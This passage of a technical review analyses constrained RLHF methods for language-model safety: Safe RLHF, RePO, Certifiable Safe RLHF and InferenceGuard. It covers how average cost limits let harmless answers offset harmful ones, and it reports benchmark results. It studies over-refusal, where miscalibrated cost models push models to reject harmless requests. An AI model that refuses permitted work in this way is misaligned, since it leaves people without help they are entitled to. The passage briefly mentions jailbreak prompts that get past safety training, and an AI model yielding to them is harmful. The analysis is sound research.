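$$\lambda_{\max} > \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T} H_{\Delta} P_{\min}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $T$ is the length of an episode, $H_{\Delta}$ is the smallest difference between two costs and $P_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of reaching any state in the sampled runs. Even if $R_{\max}$, $H_{\Delta}$ and $P_{\min}$ are all 1, an episode of 1,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$ requires a cap of about 2.3 million on the multiplier. Multipliers that large would make training very unstable. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$, which may be too low for the guarantee that the system returns to the feasible set to hold.

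FISOR's theorems concern its target policy. If the values are exact, the weights give the best policy for the third stage's objective, and a diffusion model with unlimited capacity and data can reproduce it. The reward advantages in that objective come from a policy that ignores safety, so the theorems do not rule out the loss in the example with the shortcut. Zheng and colleagues write that FISOR can "guarantee safety satisfaction in all tasks", but this refers to measured average costs under a positive limit.

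The theorems of Li and colleagues also assume exact values, as well as deterministic dynamics. The theorems cover only the target for a single update, so Li and colleagues test the trained policy's safety experimentally.

None of the trial-and-error learning methods covered here has been proven to avoid violations during training. Yu and colleagues are working on safer exploration, and Ganai and colleagues leave limits on violations during training to future work.

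## Language models, where each prompt is a starting state

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the current state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Transitions are deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The starting distribution is the distribution of prompts.

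Every state contains the prompt it came from, so a stationary policy can always act differently for different starts, whereas the car's policy needed memory to record whether the car had just been in a skid. In theory, each prompt is therefore a separate problem, connected to the others only by a limit on the average cost across prompts. In practice, one network answers all prompts, so training on one prompt also changes the responses to others.

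The reward usually comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its original version.

### One limit for all prompts

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a limit on harm. Annotators judged helpfulness and harm separately, and labelled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One network learned to score the helpfulness $R(x,y)$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Another, the cost model, learned a score $C(x,y)$ that is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

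Dai and colleagues first state a hard constraint, $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every response the model might give. Because this is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they replace it with an average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d.$$

A single adjustable multiplier enforces the limit. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. Each round also used new preference data, and from the second round Dai and colleagues added prompts that had provoked harmful responses, so the constraint was not the only cause of the drop. They tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harm as well as the adjustable multiplier.

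The average form is still common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the standard constrained objective, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from it and develops a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes it as a relaxation of a limit on the cost of the model's outputs.

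### How a harmless answer can pay for a harmful one

The cost scores in Safe RLHF can be negative, so very harmless responses can offset harmful ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second response is harmful. If costs could not be negative, an average limit of zero would rule out all harm.

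Adding rewards to such an example shows why training might lead there. Suppose half of all prompts are a harmless question and half are a harmful request.

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | plain answer | 5 | −4 |
| Harmless question | answer full of warnings | 4 | −10 |
| Harmful request | refuse | 0 | −6 |
| Harmful request | comply | 6 | 8 |

Giving plain answers and always complying has an average cost of 2, which is above the limit. The model can lower this cost by refusing harmful requests, which gives up 3/7 of a unit of helpfulness per unit of cost removed, or by adding warnings to harmless answers, which gives up only 1/6. The best policy under the average limit therefore complies with every harmful request and adds warnings to two thirds of its harmless answers. This brings the average cost to zero and the average helpfulness to about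 5.2. With a limit on each response, the model would give plain answers to harmless requests and refuse every harmful one, for an average helpfulness of 2.5.

### Penalising each harmful response

Peng and colleagues return to the constraint on each response. Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max\{C(x,y),\, 0\}\big]$$

together with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. A response with a negative cost earns no credit, so it can't pay for a harmful one. In the two-prompt example, any $\lambda$ above 0.75 makes refusal the better response to the harmful request and leaves no reason to add warnings to the harmless answer.

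At each update, RePO divides a batch of responses into safe and unsafe ones. For safe responses, it only increases helpfulness. For unsafe ones, it uses $(R - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$, so helpfulness counts for less as $\lambda$ grows. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises whenever the batch contains harm, never falls, and stops at a cap. Because RePO penalises only the cost above zero, a high weight is less damaging here than in the car example, where the growing multiplier also discouraged going fast within the limit.

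To test the effect of compensation, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. A cost model released with Safe RLHF was used to calculate the average cost and the first safe share. For the second safe share, GPT-4 judged responses to a largely different set of prompts.

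| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
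| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Llama3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost well below the limit of zero, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe. RePO had the highest share of safe responses for both models, although some of its responses still exceeded the limit. The Alpaca-7B comparison apparently used models that the developers of the other methods had released, so training differences other than the penalty may have contributed to the gap.

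### Other changes to the constraint

A rectified penalty does not prevent compensation if it applies to the average. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \lambda \max\big\{\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] - d,\; 0\big\}$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. This avoids the difficulty that several policies tie at the correct multiplier, because the penalty begins exactly at the limit. But in the two-prompt example, every $\lambda$ above 1/6 still leads to complying with all harmful requests. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the method enforces safety on average and "not per-sample".

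They state as a theorem that if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, a penalty of $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the average cost within $\varepsilon$ of the limit. But the argument requires a penalty of $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, because the rewards of two policies can differ by $2R_{\max}$. Like the earlier bounds for capped multipliers, the theorem assumes that some policy meets the limit.

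Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled examples, which gives scores between 0 and 1. If it always gave harmful responses a 1 and harmless ones a 0, the average cost would be the share of harmful responses. A limit of 0.05 would then allow 5% of responses to be harmful, which could include every response to a rare kind of prompt.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new method had a win rate of 59% against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past safety training, 106 of its responses were safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. However, the new method's own cost model judged whether the jailbreak responses were safe. The experiments also changed the cost model and the penalty together, so they don't show which change helped.

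Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare a policy's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. They require first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the share of responses above any given cost may not be larger than under the reference policy. A policy whose two responses have costs of −10 and 5 would fail against a reference policy whose responses both have a cost of −1, even though its average cost is lower. Because this standard is relative, it is weak if the reference policy often causes harm.

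### Tracking a safety budget while the model writes

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, leave the model's weights alone and search for a safe response as the model writes it. Their method, InferenceGuard, adapts the budget tracking of Sootla and colleagues. The state is the text so far plus a safety state $z_t$, the remaining budget, which starts at $d$ and follows the update rule given earlier. The reward for helpfulness arrives only at the end of the response. Ji and colleagues reshape it so that exhausting the budget outweighs any helpfulness:

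$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t > 0, \\ -\infty & \text{if } z_t \le 0. \end{cases}$$

In practice a large finite penalty $n$ replaces the infinite one.

Searching over complete texts would be slow, so InferenceGuard can use a critic, a network that predicts how a partial response will turn out. The critic's inputs come from the language model's latent space, the numbers the model computes internally while reading the text. These inputs determine which tokens the model is likely to write next. Ji and colleagues prove that if they also determine the costs and transitions, then an optimal policy based on them and $z_t$ is also optimal for the original text.

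The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the language models in the tests. It predicts whether any budget will be left at the end and how helpful the finished response will be. Ji and colleagues train it on complete responses sampled from the unmodified language model, so it predicts whether that model's usual continuation would stay within the budget. A more careful continuation might stay within the budget even when the usual one would not. The critic therefore estimates one policy's feasible set, which may be smaller than the largest feasible set.

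The search samples many continuations of 32 tokens, scores them and keeps the best quarter. A continuation gets the penalty $n$ as its score if the critic estimates that its chance of finishing within the budget is 50% or less. When no candidate passes, the search tries again and blocks, at each position, the tokens that failed candidates used there.

### What "almost surely" depends on

The theorem is that if an optimal policy for the reshaped problem has a finite expected cost, its responses stay within the budget almost surely, meaning with probability one. Responses over the budget have an infinite penalty, so any positive probability of producing them would make the expected cost infinite.

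The theorem's finite-cost condition assumes that the model can stay within the budget, so the theorem does not apply to a prompt if every possible response exceeds the budget. The theorem is also about an optimal policy, whereas the search examines a limited number of candidates with an imperfect critic. "Safe" means only that the learned cost model gives the response an acceptable score.

The theory also assumes that safety costs are never negative, but many of the average costs in the experiments were. If harmless passages have negative costs, they can restore budget that a harmful passage has used up. One of InferenceGuard's scoring rules checks the actual budget only at the end, so it could again allow compensation, this time within a single response, by accepting harmful instructions followed by enough harmless text.

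Ji and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which comes from the third round of Safe RLHF. The table gives the average reward and the share of responses within a budget of 10. Beam search also keeps the best of many continuations, and ARGS chooses one token at a time.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 6.15, 29.47% | 5.83, 75.89% |
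| Beam search, fixed multiplier | 6.69, 52.43% | 8.63, 87.35% |
| Beam search, tracked budget | 8.69, 61.79% | 10.31, 97.36% |
| ARGS guided by cost | 0.19, 81.6% | 0.01, 98.4% |
| InferenceGuard | 7.08, 88.14% | 10.26, 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81, 91.04% | 10.27, 100% |

In beam search, tracking the budget gave higher reward and better safety than using a fixed multiplier. Ji and colleagues explain that a fixed multiplier keeps pushing already safe responses to become safer, which reduces their reward. InferenceGuard is much slower than ordinary use. With the critic, Alpaca-7B took 71 seconds to produce a response instead of 1.1.

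The same cost model guided the search and measured its success, so the 100% result shows only that the search can satisfy this cost model. People might still find some of the responses harmful. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

### Can a prompt have no acceptable response?

Dai and colleagues treat refusing as safe but unhelpful. If every prompt has some refusal with a cost of zero or less, then every prompt is feasible. The infeasible half of the split objective would then never apply, and the objective would be to find the most helpful response that is not harmful.

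A limit on each response risks over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, because the model has to withhold every useful answer that the cost model wrongly scores as harmful. An average limit lets low costs on other responses offset such errors. The combined cost model in *Safe RLHF* agreed with human safety labels on about 86% of test responses. Pandit and colleagues attribute some errors to training on comparisons. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can raise a harmless response's cost above zero because the other responses are even safer.

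They also used XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. Among Safe RLHF's responses, human reviewers counted 221 correct answers to harmless prompts and 179 correct refusals. Safe RLHF's cost model counted only 18 correct answers and 14 correct refusals. In another example, it classified as unsafe a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

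If a cost model also penalises refusals, some prompts may have no acceptable response. The evidence for this comes from the developers of a competing method and is hard to reconcile with other results. In their tests, Safe RLHF's cost model accepted 9.4% of Safe RLHF responses (94 of 1,000), while the version used by Peng and colleagues accepted 90.58% on different prompts. A high cost for one refusal also does not show that the prompt is infeasible, because a refusal worded differently may have a lower cost.

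The InferenceGuard results suggest that a response within the budget usually exists. With Beaver-7B-v3, the search found one for every test prompt, so the 9% failure rate with Alpaca-7B was probably due to the search or the underlying model. A stricter budget might have given a different result.

The response with the lowest cost may not be a sensible refusal. ARGS guided by cost had the lowest average cost of all the methods on Alpaca-7B, but its reward was close to zero. Ji and colleagues report that most ARGS answers were very short, and the examples they print are barely coherent.

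A prompt can also be infeasible because several cost limits cannot all be met at once. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, learn separate cost functions from examples of good and bad behaviour, each with its own limit. They suggest costs for toxic language and factual errors, and a short refusal can meet both limits. The limits can conflict only if at least one cost penalises saying too little, such as a cost for withholding urgent help.

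Suppose a user asks what to do after an accidental overdose, and the combined cost model penalises both refusing and giving medical instructions.

| Response | Helpfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| refuse | 0 | 2 |
| give brief first aid and an emergency number | 3 | 1 |
| give detailed treatment instructions | 8 | 6 |

With a limit of zero, no response is acceptable. The split objective chooses brief first aid, which has the lowest cost, and RePO's objective does the same if $\lambda$ is above 1. Under an average limit, with the weight of 1/6 on cost from the two-prompt example, the model gives detailed instructions and offsets their cost with warnings on other prompts. InferenceGuard with a budget of zero assigns all three responses the same penalty, so the penalty does not favor the least harmful one. Of the four methods, only the split objective distinguishes prompts that have an acceptable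 response from those that have none. RePO comes closest among the others, but it sorts responses by cost rather than prompts by feasibility.

Minimising cost on infeasible prompts also requires more of the cost model than enforcing a limit does, because the model has to rank harmful responses correctly as well as separate them from harmless ones. The combined cost model in *Safe RLHF* ranked only about 70% of pairs in the same order as the annotators.
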